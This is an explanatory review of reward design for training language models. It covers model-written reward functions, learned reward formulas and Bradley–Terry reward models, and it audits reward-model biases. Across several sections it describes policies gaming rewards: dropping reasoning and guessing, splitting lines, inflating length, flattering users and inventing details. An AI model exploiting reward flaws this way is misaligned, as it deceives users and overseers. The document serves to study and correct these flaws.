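The top-ranked reward is only a few lines of code. It counts the non-empty lines in the model's reasoning and gives 3 points for three or more, 2 for two, 1 for one, and −1 if there is no reasoning block. The answer does not affect the score. The second-ranked reward gives points for any written calculation, such as a sum, whether or not it is correct.

Rewards like these can help by separating answers that would otherwise tie. The hand-written rewards already check the answer, so a second answer check repeats that signal, while a reward for written working adds a new one. Of the ten best, four scored only the reasoning, four combined the reasoning with the answer, and two scored only the answer. Like a format bonus, a reward for written working stops having an effect once the policy has learned to write several lines every time. At least 90% of the trained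 model's answers seem to have reached that point, because the tenth percentile was three lines.

Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the policy trained on this reward did not pad its reasoning with useless lines. Its answers averaged 6.1 lines, twice what it needed for full marks, but correct answers had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 compared with 5.5), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63% compared with 51%).

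That is a weak test, because the code ignores empty lines, so this padding would never have earned anything. A model could instead exploit the reward by splitting one sentence over three lines or adding filler text. A comparison with a policy trained on the hand-written rewards alone would be more informative, since it would show what the extra reward changed. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't rule out subtler hacks. The accuracy figures are better evidence, because however the model earned the extra points, it gave more correct answers in readable form than it did without them.

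Three of the 50 rewards had the opposite effect:

- One paid 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and less for a correct answer with more. The policy learned to write almost no reasoning and then an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 3.0%.
- Another took away a point if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning, to stop the model from copying it there. But working out a problem normally means writing down the result. The model learned to avoid the right number and then guess, and got 5.5% right.
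- A third paid 3 points for reasoning between 100 and 400 characters long and took away a point otherwise. Harder problems need more room than that, and accuracy was 9.4%.

Each of these rewards sounds reasonable, and a human designer might well have written it. Ahmadi and colleagues blame penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct. That explanation fits the second and third rewards, but they say the first gave its bonus only for correct answers. That restriction, recommended earlier for format bonuses, evidently isn't enough when the bonus also discourages the work needed to find the answer.

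These failures are also the best argument for searching. A 50-minute training run exposed each one, so nobody had to foresee them. A designer who writes one reward and uses it for a long training run doesn't get this early check.

### How much of the gain is real?

Ahmadi and colleagues used the same 1,319 problems to rank the candidates, guide the next round, choose the ensembles and report the final result. This produces *selection bias*. The best of many noisy scores is probably due partly to luck, so it overstates how well the winner would do on new problems.

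Three runs of the best ensemble, which differed only in their seed, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If all 50 rewards were equally good and their scores varied by that much, the best would still score about 4 points above the average by chance. The two additional runs scored 65.2% and 62.7%, both below the original 66.0%, as expected when the original was selected for its high score. So luck probably accounts for a few points of the 22-point gain, but it can't account for all of it.

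New seeds correct for luck in training, but they don't show whether the chosen rewards happen to suit these particular problems. Ahmadi and colleagues tested no other benchmark. They could have avoided the problem by setting aside some of the training problems for the search and saving the test set for the end. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses a validation set in a related experiment, where a language model proposes changes to GRPO training and learns from the results. The issue is less serious in robot simulators, which can generate new starting conditions as needed.

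The short training runs may matter more. A reward that helps the model learn quickly will be ahead at 500 steps even if the hand-written rewards would have caught up by step 2,000. Accuracy was probably still rising when training stopped, since an early five-reward ensemble trained for 300 steps reached 59.1%, while those trained for 500 steps reached 64% to 66%. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest longer runs for the top rewards, but a fair comparison would require longer runs for the hand-written rewards too.

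The experiment also doesn't compare model-written code with hand-written code, because the hand-written rewards were used throughout. It shows that model-written terms can improve a particular hand-written reward, and that reward was probably not hard to improve. Kimi K2 had 50 attempts with scores to guide it, while nobody made a comparable effort to tune the baseline. An engineer might also have thought of rewarding three lines of reasoning. The evidence from robots is stronger in this respect, because Eureka's rewards replaced the reward functions written by the people who had designed the tasks, and were compared with them.

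The biggest uncertainty is about formatting. Under strict parsing, the ensemble of the top three rewards scores 7.5 points below the best ensemble. Under flexible parsing, its score rises by 9.2 points and the gap disappears, because its policy had solved just as many problems but had often put the answer in the wrong place. All four results with flexible scores lie between 66.9% and 67.7% on that measure, so the differences among their strict scores came almost entirely from formatting.

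Better use of tags could also explain part of the gain over the hand-written rewards. If the policy trained on those rewards alone also gained 9.2 points under flexible parsing, the best ensemble's 22-point advantage would shrink to about 14. If it gained more, the advantage would be smaller still. Ahmadi and colleagues give no flexible score for that policy, and no score at all for Llama before training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better mathematics and how much from better use of tags. Scoring the hand-written baseline's answers with the flexible parser would resolve much of this uncertainty without any new training.

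## Can the model that writes the rewards be trained too?

In Eureka and in the experiment by Ahmadi and colleagues, the model that writes the candidate rewards receives the results of earlier rounds in its prompt, but its weights never change, so each new search starts with the same model. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains that model too. Its method, DERL, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on a proposed reward, and also to train the reward-writing model based on how well that policy performs.

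### From four primitives to one formula

The model that proposes rewards, the *proposer*, has only 0.5 billion parameters. It writes an arithmetic formula rather than free-form code. The formula combines four *primitives*, small scoring functions that people wrote in advance, using constants that the proposer sets.

Two of the test environments are text-based worlds in which an agent acts over many steps: ALFWorld, with household tasks, and ScienceWorld, with elementary-school science. There the first primitive, g1, is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The other three come from a *process reward*, which scores each step along the way. They are its averages over the first, middle and last third of the attempt. If an agent takes six steps that earn 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, these averages are 0.5, 1 and 0. If it also completes the task, its four primitives are (1, 0.5, 1, 0).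 One formula from the search was

R = g1 + g2 · (g3/2) − g4/3

which gives this attempt 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 − 0 = 1.25. The same steps without success would earn 0.25.

A designer with four such signals might average them instead. If step rewards are always 0 or 1, a failed attempt with perfect steps would then get 0.75, while a successful one whose steps all got 0 would get only 0.25. Under the formula above, a failed attempt gets at most 0.5 and a successful one at least 0.67.

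Before the search, the proposer is trained on a small set of valid formulas to learn the format. In each round it writes eight formulas, and the system trains a separate copy of the policy with each one, all from the same starting point. The proposer's reward for a formula is the resulting policy's success rate on validation tasks, or zero if the formula can't be computed.

### The outer-loop gradient

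Write P_ψ(φ) for the probability that a proposer with weights ψ writes the formula φ, and v(φ) for the validation score of a policy trained on it. The proposer should maximise the expected score

J(ψ) = Σ P_ψ(φ) · v(φ)

where the sum runs over all formulas. Changing ψ changes how often the proposer writes each formula, but not how good the formula is once written. The derivative therefore falls only on P_ψ, and because ∇P = P · ∇log P, it equals

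∇J(ψ) = E[v(φ) · ∇ log P_ψ(φ)]

The average is over the proposer's own formulas, so a sample of eight can estimate it. DERL uses GRPO for this, which replaces each raw score with its advantage within the group:

∇J(ψ) ≈ (1/8) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log P_ψ(φᵢ)

This expression leaves out GRPO's limits on the size of each update. It doesn't require a derivative of v with respect to the formula or the policy's weights, because it treats training and testing the policy as a black box that takes in a formula and returns a number. Older "meta-gradient" methods do differentiate through one or more updates of the inner training. Cheng and colleagues originally called their method *Differentiable* Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning, which made it sound like a meta-gradient method, but it uses the same estimator that earlier researchers used to train generators of neural-network designs.

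In one round of the ALFWorld search, three formulas produced policies with validation scores of 0.848, 0.859 and 0.898, and the other five scored 0.01 or less. The advantages were +1.24, +1.27 and +1.36 for the three that worked and about −0.8 for the rest. These advantages strongly discourage the proposer from writing broken formulas but give it almost no information about which working formula is best.

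### Results on agents and mathematics

The hardest version of each agent benchmark tests the policy on types of task that were not in its training. In ALFWorld, the policy is trained on four task types and tested on two others. The policy is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The table shows success rates in per cent. GiGPO assigns credit to individual steps, and RLVMR is the best of the hand-designed process rewards. Cheng and colleagues took the figures for both from the RLVMR paper and ran the other baselines themselves.

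| Reward or method | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Average of the primitives | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 48.0 | 25.8 | 4.7 |
| RLVMR | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| DERL | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL, population variant | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

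On new ALFWorld task types, averaging the primitives raises the success rate by less than a point over the outcome reward, while the learned formula more than doubles it. Both rewards use the same four signals, so apart from luck in training, the difference must come from how the signals are combined. Not counting the search for the formula, the final DERL policy trained for 100 steps, the same as RLVMR, while the other baselines trained for 150.

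In the *population variant*, all eight copies start each round from the best policy of the previous round instead of restarting, so the reward can change as the policy improves. Its results are hard to interpret. In ALFWorld it gains 11 points on new task types and almost nothing on familiar ones, while in ScienceWorld it gains 50 points on familiar tasks and almost nothing on new types. The variant also combines changing the reward with keeping the best of eight policies in every round, which would probably help even if the reward stayed the same. A run that kept the best policy each round but never changed the reward would separate the two effects.

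In mathematics, the policy was Qwen2.5-3B and there were four primitives: a correct final answer, an answer in the required box, wording such as "step 1", and the correct answer appearing anywhere in the text. Averaging these can give a right answer and a wrong one the same score. A correct boxed answer without the step wording satisfies three of the four, and so does a response that mentions the correct answer and uses the step wording but boxes a wrong answer.

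Cheng and colleagues trained on two sets of problems together, GSM8K and the harder competition problems of MATH. Compared with the outcome reward, averaging lowered accuracy on MATH from 58.8% to 55.8% but raised it on GSM8K from 82.6% to 86.5%. DERL kept the benefit on GSM8K, scoring 87.0%, and avoided the loss on MATH, scoring 60.2%. Its MATH score is only 1.4 points above the outcome reward's, however, and this gain could be noise, since Ahmadi and colleagues saw a standard deviation of 1.7 points between seeds in a different setup.

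Another method in the same paper used much less compute and did better on MATH. Cheng and colleagues took a small network of arithmetic operations with 12 adjustable weights and fitted it to reproduce the outcome reward from the primitives. The fitting used answers that a model had already written, so it didn't require training a policy. A policy then trained on the fitted reward reached 62.9% on MATH and 85.5% on GSM8K. They suggest that the fitted reward is a denser, more forgiving version of the answer check. The result weakens the case for a compute-intensive search in mathematics.

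### How much does training the proposer add?

DERL could beat fixed rewards just because it tries dozens of formulas, as any search would. Cheng and colleagues report that the trained proposer still discovers useful rewards when they hold computation equal.

The paper lists the formulas from four rounds of the ALFWorld search, with their validation scores. In the first two rounds, about half score zero or close to it, some only because of an extra bracket. In the fourth round every formula works, but the best score is 0.898, barely higher than the 0.895 of the first round. Cheng and colleagues take the rise in the *average* score as evidence that the proposer is learning. It is, but much of what the proposer learns is to avoid formulas that a random search could discard at the end.

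Chance affects the ranking of the working formulas. The same formula scored 0.885 in the first round and 0.875 in the fourth. Once all eight formulas work, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies such small differences, so the proposer increasingly learns from noise. The validation score did identify one poor formula, which scored 0.779, lower than any other working formula on the list. It appears to give all four primitives equal weight, which under GRPO is equivalent to averaging them.

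Very different formulas did well. One gave 1 for success and 0.0001 or less for everything else, and scored 0.865. It resembles an outcome reward, except that the process reward breaks ties when every attempt in a group fails, for the same reason that a format bonus of 0.01 still had an effect. The design is sensible, and a person could write it quickly.

### Correcting a faulty term

DERL can in principle correct some errors in a hand-written reward, because it scores each formula by how well the policy trained with it performs on validation tasks. Suppose a primitive had the wrong sign, so that it penalised what it was meant to reward. Formulas that gave it a positive weight would train worse policies, and the proposer would write such formulas less often. A formula that gave it a negative weight would reverse the error and score better. Training with a fixed weighted sum would not correct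 the mistake.

The ALFWorld search shows this pressure acting on the proposer's mistakes. In the second round, the proposer wrote a formula with a minus sign in front of task success, and the policy trained on it scored 0.002. The formulas listed for the next two rounds all reward success.

A reversed sign is about the easiest fault to repair, though, because the primitive keeps all its information and multiplying it by −1 corrects it. If a primitive measures the wrong thing, the search can at best leave it out, and if no primitive measures something that users care about, no formula can account for it. The repair also relies on a validation score that doesn't share the fault. Suppose the validation program in the mathematics experiment had accepted the right number anywhere in the text. A policy that listed several candidate answers would have scored well, and the search would have favoured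 the primitive that rewards doing so.

A negative learned weight can mean that a reward term is faulty, but it can also mean that the weight hardly matters. One of the two formulas tied for the top score in the ALFWorld list subtracts five times the process reward for the last third of the attempt, although nothing was wrong with that primitive. Under this formula, an agent can lose far more by taking good steps near the end than it gains by finishing the task. The policy still reached 0.898, perhaps because that part of the process reward varied little between attempts.

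### What people still choose, and what the search costs

People make the two most important decisions in DERL when they write the primitives and choose the measure of success. The process reward behind three of the agent primitives draws on RLVMR, the strongest hand-designed competitor in the table, so DERL refines a good human design more than it replaces one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the proposer can't create a signal outside the set it is given. The method also needs tasks whose success a program can check, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

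The comparison also left out learned reward models, on the grounds that they take a lot of computing power and that correct outcomes were available anyway. That is reasonable for these tasks, but the results therefore can't show whether a learned formula is less biased than a reward model. All the policies had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and a larger model that already succeeds on most attempts might gain less from a reward for intermediate steps.

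The appendix puts the cost of the search at

formulas per round × number of rounds × cost of one inner training run

The search tests eight formulas per round, with one training run for each. It takes about ten rounds for ALFWorld, five for ScienceWorld and eight for mathematics, or roughly 80, 40 and 64 training runs before the final one. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, these runs differ in length from the final run. If the paper's "epochs" and "steps" are the same unit there, as its totals suggest, the search takes about 32 times as much training as the final policy on either benchmark. In mathematics, the system stops any run that uses more than about 1.3 times the computation of ordinary training with an outcome reward. Updating the proposer takes minutes.

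The eight runs in each round can go in parallel, which saves time but not computation. The population variant needs much less computation, about eight ordinary runs in total, because each round only continues the training for a short stretch. Either method is practical for a small model. But a single run of a frontier model is a major expense, so developers would have to search with a small model and hope that the reward suits the large one, which the experiments don't test.

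### Generating the primitives as well

*R²E* (2026) removes the need for human-written primitives by having a language model generate the space of possible rewards for simulated robots. An outer loop searches this space and keeps the five best reward functions found so far, selected using a measure of task performance that people still choose.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, try to remove both. One model, Qwen3-8B, alternates between two roles every 50 training steps. As the policy, it answers questions. As the proposer, it writes a rubric for each question, and a small judge model that never changes scores the answers against it. The proposer's reward for a rubric r is

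0.7 · (J(r, a⁺) − J(r, a⁻)) + 0.3 · (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

where J is the judge's score, a⁺ is an answer presumed to be better and a⁻ one presumed to be worse. A rubric earns more if it helps the judge tell the two apart. This is far cheaper than DERL's outer loop, because testing a rubric takes two calls to a judge and not a whole training run.

Three methods produce the answer pairs without human labels. Each pair has an answer meant to be better, a⁺, and one meant to be worse, a⁻. In the first method, a⁺ is the policy's current answer and a⁻ is its answer to the same question from 20 to 100 steps earlier, which assumes that the policy has improved. In the second, the policy writes a⁺ with a rubric and a⁻ without one. In the third, the model guesses the question from a good answer, and its answer to that guessed question is a⁻.

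After 500 policy updates, the policy trained with the trained proposer's rubrics averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks. The average was 67.5% with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B and 66.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1. Training the proposer therefore raised the average by about two points over prompting the same model. Li and colleagues also tested a leading reward model, Skywork-RM-V2, a comparison that DERL lacks. The policy trained with it averaged 59.7%.

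EvoLM's weak point is its assumption that later answers are better. In DERL, a bad formula leads to failed tasks, and the proposer receives that feedback. In EvoLM, if the policy drifts towards longer or more confident answers, its later answers will show more of that habit, and a rubric that rewards the habit will separate them from earlier ones very well. The proposer would then receive a high reward for making the bias worse. The benchmark results suggest that this didn't become a serious problem within 500 updates, but most of those benchmarks have checkable answers and don't measure tone.

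Longer training can also leave GRPO with fewer prompts to learn from. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with EvoLM's fixed alternation for 1,000 steps. For 29% of prompts at step 800 and 44% by step 1,000, all answers to the same prompt received identical rewards, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Average performance on five benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points in the second half of training.

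RACE switches to training the proposer when too many groups of answers have high and nearly identical rewards. It also checks whether the answers in a group with near-identical rewards are actually alike. If they differ, it treats the rubric as the cause and stores the answers that the rubric scored highest and lowest. It then rewards new rubrics for separating those answers in the same order. In the paper that introduced it, RACE beat fixed alternation on all eight tasks.

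But when the old rubric scored every answer the same, a fixed tie-breaking rule determines which answer counts as better. Suppose two answers both scored 0.80. A new rubric that gives the first 0.85 and the second 0.80 receives the maximum reward of 1, and one that reverses those scores receives −1, although nobody has established which answer is better. In such cases, the proposer learns to draw arbitrary distinctions.

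*EvoRubrics* (2026) uses human preferences to guard against this kind of drift. It also trains its proposer with GRPO. One part of the reward is for rubrics that tell good answers from weaker ones, and another is for agreement with human preferences, to keep the proposer from inventing idiosyncratic criteria. For a third part, the policy revises its answers to follow the new rubric, and the reward depends on how much their scores improve under "golden" rubrics defined in advance. These golden rubrics serve the same purpose as DERL's validation score, and any bias in them passes to the proposer.

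## How is a reward learned from preferences, and which irrelevant features does it come to reward?

People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, even when no program can measure success. RLHF fits a reward model to these comparisons.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

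P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of winning, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's reward plus a random error, and that these errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

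The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w won the comparison and y_l lost. If the model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the winner 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is almost three times as strong.

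The size of a reward difference therefore reflects how consistently raters choose one answer rather than how much better that answer is. A trivial flaw that every rater notices can lower the reward more than a serious error that most of them miss. The formula also treats disagreement as noise. If 60% of raters always want formal answers and 40% always want casual ones, the model fits the same scores as it would if every rater slightly preferred formal answers.

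### What a longer answer earns

Suppose that answers come in two lengths, and that raters who see two equally good answers pick the longer one 60% of the time. If b is the extra reward for length, the average loss on these pairs is

−0.6 · log σ(b) − 0.4 · log σ(−b)

This is lowest where σ(b) = 0.6, so b = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The fitting has worked correctly, because the reward model now predicts exactly how often its raters choose each option. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

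The raters only mildly prefer longer answers, but the policy can get the length bonus on every prompt. Suppose the reference policy writes the longer version half the time. By the exact solution given earlier, training with β = 1 raises that share to 60%, the same as the raters' own rate, and training with β = 0.1 raises it to 98%. GRPO can amplify the bonus further, just as it does a small format bonus. If two of four equally good answers are long, the long ones get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, as if the long ones were correct and the short ones wrong.

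Length can also outweigh quality. If raters prefer a sound answer to a flawed one 80% of the time, soundness adds ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 to the reward. If every extra 100 words added 0.41, 350 extra words would make up for the flaw. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement from RLHF. That result also casts doubt on the evaluations, which presumably favoured length too.

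### Comparisons by a judge model

Collecting comparisons from people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge model instead and train the reward model on its choices with the same loss. People and AI together curated the data for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of open reward models, and the largest version of that dataset has 40 million pairs.

The judge's preferences then replace the raters'. Huang and colleagues note that GPT-4 favours verbose answers as a judge. A judge can also be more consistent than a group of people, which makes its biases stronger. If it picks the longer of two equally good answers 90% of the time, the fitted bonus is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20, over five times the bonus from the human raters above. DeepSeek-AI showed the answers in random order, which prevents a preference for the first answer from favouring one kind of answer but doesn't reduce a preference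 for length.

### Testing five reward models for known biases

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-V2 family, including Skywork-V2-8B, which is built on Llama and led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. A fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older, weaker model built on DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, they gave each reward model pairs of answers to grade-school maths problems, one correct and one wrong. They then replaced the correct answers, which averaged 171 words, with wordier versions averaging 477. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often in both cases.

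To test for overconfidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers on four benchmarks and measured how much less often each reward model then preferred them to wrong answers stated directly. To test for sycophancy, they added to the prompt a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion.

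| Reward model | Prefers correct answer, concise | Prefers correct answer, wordy | Loss when correct answer hedges | Sides with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
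| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

DeBERTa shows the classic bias towards longer answers. It can't tell right from wrong at normal lengths, but picks the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer is longer. The four newer models err in the opposite direction, and Fein and colleagues suggest that the models' developers overcorrected when they curated data against verbosity. But on the varied answers in RewardBench 2, the same four models tended to give longer answers higher rewards. So a reward model can penalise padding in mathematics and reward length elsewhere, and a single figure for "length bias" can fail to show either tendency.

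On one set of maths questions, Skywork-V2-8B scored a confident wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one about 73% of the time. Training a policy on such scores strongly rewards it for sounding sure.

The sycophancy figures probably include some instability. When the user suggested the correct answer, Skywork-V2-8B switched away from that answer on 11% of questions, although it had chosen it without the suggestion. Merely adding a sentence to the prompt evidently changes some rankings. This instability can't explain most of the 31%, let alone the 58% and 63%.

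Because a reward model scores one answer at a time, Fein and colleagues tested the effect of order by rearranging the options in the question. When the options were listed in a sentence, DeBERTa did better with the correct option last, while the newer models usually did better with it first. Skywork-V2-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points between the two positions on maths questions, but by less than 4 points on the other three benchmarks.

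The fifth test checked whether the reward favored the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, the researchers calculated how much more probable each text was under one language model than under a panel of others, and compared this with its reward. The average correlation was about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. This is weaker evidence of bias than the other tests provided, because they kept the content of the answer fixed, whereas here text typical of a better model may deserve a higher reward.

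### Searching for biases nobody suspected

All five of those tests started from a suspicion. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model supply the suspicions instead. They define a bias as a feature that the reward model favours and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dislikes. The search for such features in Skywork-V2-8B worked as follows:

1. Six open language models answered prompts on one of 20 topics, such as medical advice or workplace email, and the reward model scored the answers.
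2. A language model read the scored answers and proposed features that seemed to raise the reward.
3. Another model rewrote answers to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. The average change in reward measured how much the reward model favoured it, and the judge compared the two versions.
4. A language model wrote variations on the most promising features, and the cycle repeated.

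The remaining candidates were then tested on new prompts with three different rewriting models, in case one rewriter had also changed something else. Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test, ten passed for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest feature was triple spacing between words. On questions about politics, it raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of 1.2 points corresponds to a predicted 77% chance that raters would choose the triple-spaced text. Triple spacing gained 2.4 points when users wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed, but lost 3.7 points in workplace emails. The search found this feature by accident, after one sampled answer contained a typo. The model varied "spelling errors" into "repeated words", then "extra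 spacing" and finally "triple spaces".

Invented evidence is a more worrying case. When users asked about events that never happened, adding an unsourced quotation from a named official raised the reward by 1.1 to 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues then tested a feature they wrote themselves, specific made-up details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.5 points, but the judge preferred the versions containing them only 16% of the time.

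Some of the other findings are debatable. For example, the reward model favours suggesting that users who believe a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional if the topic is distressing. The judge model preferred answers without this suggestion, but some people would consider it kind. The method finds disagreements between the two models, and someone still has to decide which is right. Wang and colleagues did this by hand in the last filtering step. *RewardExplainer* (2026) relies less on a judge's judgements, because it counts a feature as a potential bias only if the reward model disagrees with a human preference and edits to the answer confirm the feature's effect.

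Wang and colleagues also tested the first step by planting biases in a reward model. It often found them, even when other influences on the reward were strong, but mainly when a fair share of the sampled answers already had the feature. Later rounds can find rarer features, such as the triple spaces. Repeated rounds seemed to work better than a single large round with the same number of candidates, although the researchers ran each version only once. The search found candidates in only seven of the 20 topics, so it probably missed some biases.

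Not every bias matters in training. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so a policy would be unlikely to discover the bonus for them. But language models do invent details, so the bias toward invented details is much more likely to affect training.

Other biases appear only when the prompt contains particular information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested Skywork-V2-8B on pairs in which one answer drew on stored memories about the user. When its input included the memories, the reward model chose that answer 81% of the time, compared with 45% for the human annotators. Without the memories, the model chose it 20% of the time.

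### Better data and a changed loss

The most direct fix is to collect better comparisons. RM-Bench tests reward models partly on hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an earlier Skywork model built on Llama 8B ranked 49% of these pairs correctly, no better than guessing. Skywork-V2-8B ranked 87% correctly, and a version trained on the 40 million pairs reached 94%. The smallest model in the new family scored only 55%, so the underlying language model matters as well as the data. But curating data helps most with biases the curators know about, and both audits found overcorrection, overconfidence and a preference for invented quotations in this same family.

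Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, change the training objective instead. Their target is *counterfactual invariance*: an answer's reward should stay the same if only the irrelevant feature changes. Nobody can observe the same answer at every possible length, so they enforce a weaker condition that invariance implies. They sort answers into groups by length and add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

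loss + λ · (sum of the differences between the groups' reward distributions)

A large λ forces the model to give short and long answers similar rewards overall. This is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it. The penalty can also remove real information. If the longer answers in the data are more thorough, for example, it discourages the model from rewarding thoroughness. A variant applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which should reduce this problem.

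They report that the method reduces sycophancy as well as length bias, but their sycophancy test was easy. It required removing a bonus for one fixed phrase, which is much simpler than teaching a model when agreement is deserved. They put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and before the rejected one in the rest. A plain Bradley–Terry model with that phrase as its only feature would learn a bonus of 1.39 for it.

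### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining isn't always practical, so several methods correct the scores of an existing reward model. Huang and colleagues assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They use a smooth curve to estimate the bias as the average reward of answers of similar length, then subtract it. If answers of about 100 words average 1.0 and answers of about 300 words average 2.0, a 100-word answer that scores 1.5 is corrected to 0.5 and a 300-word answer that scores 2.2 is corrected to 0.2, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

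Correcting 300,000 scores for length takes 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on the original RewardBench by 3.1 points on average, with changes from −1.0 to +9.2. A simpler correction, a fixed penalty per character, gained 2.2 points. Both corrections assume that longer answers aren't better on average, which is false for many kinds of question.

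Another problem is that the curve pools answers to different prompts, while training depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested the correction on five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution*. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

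The method that Fein and colleagues propose, *mechanistic reward shaping*, works inside the network. Just before the final layer, a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over wordy answers and over concise ones, and scale the difference to get a direction p of length one. They then replace h with

h − α(p · h)p

before computing the reward. With α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along p, so differences between answers along that direction no longer affect the score.

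This worked well for length and hedging. On the wordy correct answers, the Allen Institute model's accuracy rose from 56% to 76% and the larger Qwen model's from 71% to 81%, though Skywork-V2-8B gained only 2 points, which could be chance. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 84% to 47%, as it should have, because it had relied only on length. The average loss from hedging almost disappeared in every model.

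The hedging repair overcorrected, however. Before the repair, the four newer models nearly always preferred a direct correct answer to a hedged one on questions they ranked correctly. After it, they preferred the hedged version in roughly a quarter to nearly half of these cases. The right repair strength also varies between models. In a related test of whether reward models favour stated confidence only when an answer is correct, a strength of α = 1 doubled the larger Qwen model's score and cut Skywork-V2-8B's by more than half.

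Fein and colleagues show that overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point on average, and by no more than 5 points. A 5-point drop is large, since about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard. When reward models picked the best of 64 answers to the same prompt, the setting closest to training, the length repair also reduced the average correlation between reward and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04.

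*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights of the final layer instead of h. The two edits give identical scores if the final layer is linear and both use the same direction at full strength. *BiasReducer* also adds a way to choose which edits to apply. It learns directions for several features, including length, confidence and sycophancy, limits each edit so that accuracy on held-out comparisons barely falls, and applies the edits that matter most for a new dataset. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, average accuracy over five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% after retraining with an established method. On another test, where style conflicts with human preference, a small Skywork model's accuracy rose from 23% to 40%, still worse than guessing.

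### Biases that resist repair

Removing a direction fails when the irrelevant feature and the useful one share it, as Fein and colleagues found with sycophancy. On one benchmark, their repair reduced how often a user's wrong answer swayed Skywork-V2-8B, from 31% to 18%. But on questions the model had got wrong, it also reduced how often a user's correct suggestion helped, from 36% to 16%. Users are often right, so agreement with them is evidence of quality, and the reward model apparently stores useful agreement and sycophancy together. On maths questions, the repair increased how often a user's wrong answer swayed the Allen Institute model, from 76% to 89%.

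The researchers don't expect a simple correction to work for model-specific style either, because style is mixed with content and may depend on the prompt. Preferences that a reward model inherits from its base model's pretraining are a separate problem and may be just as hard to isolate.

Successfully correcting one bias in a reward can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on scores from Skywork-V2-8B, minus a penalty for each token. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds each. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so training on the reward model alone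 didn't cause these changes.

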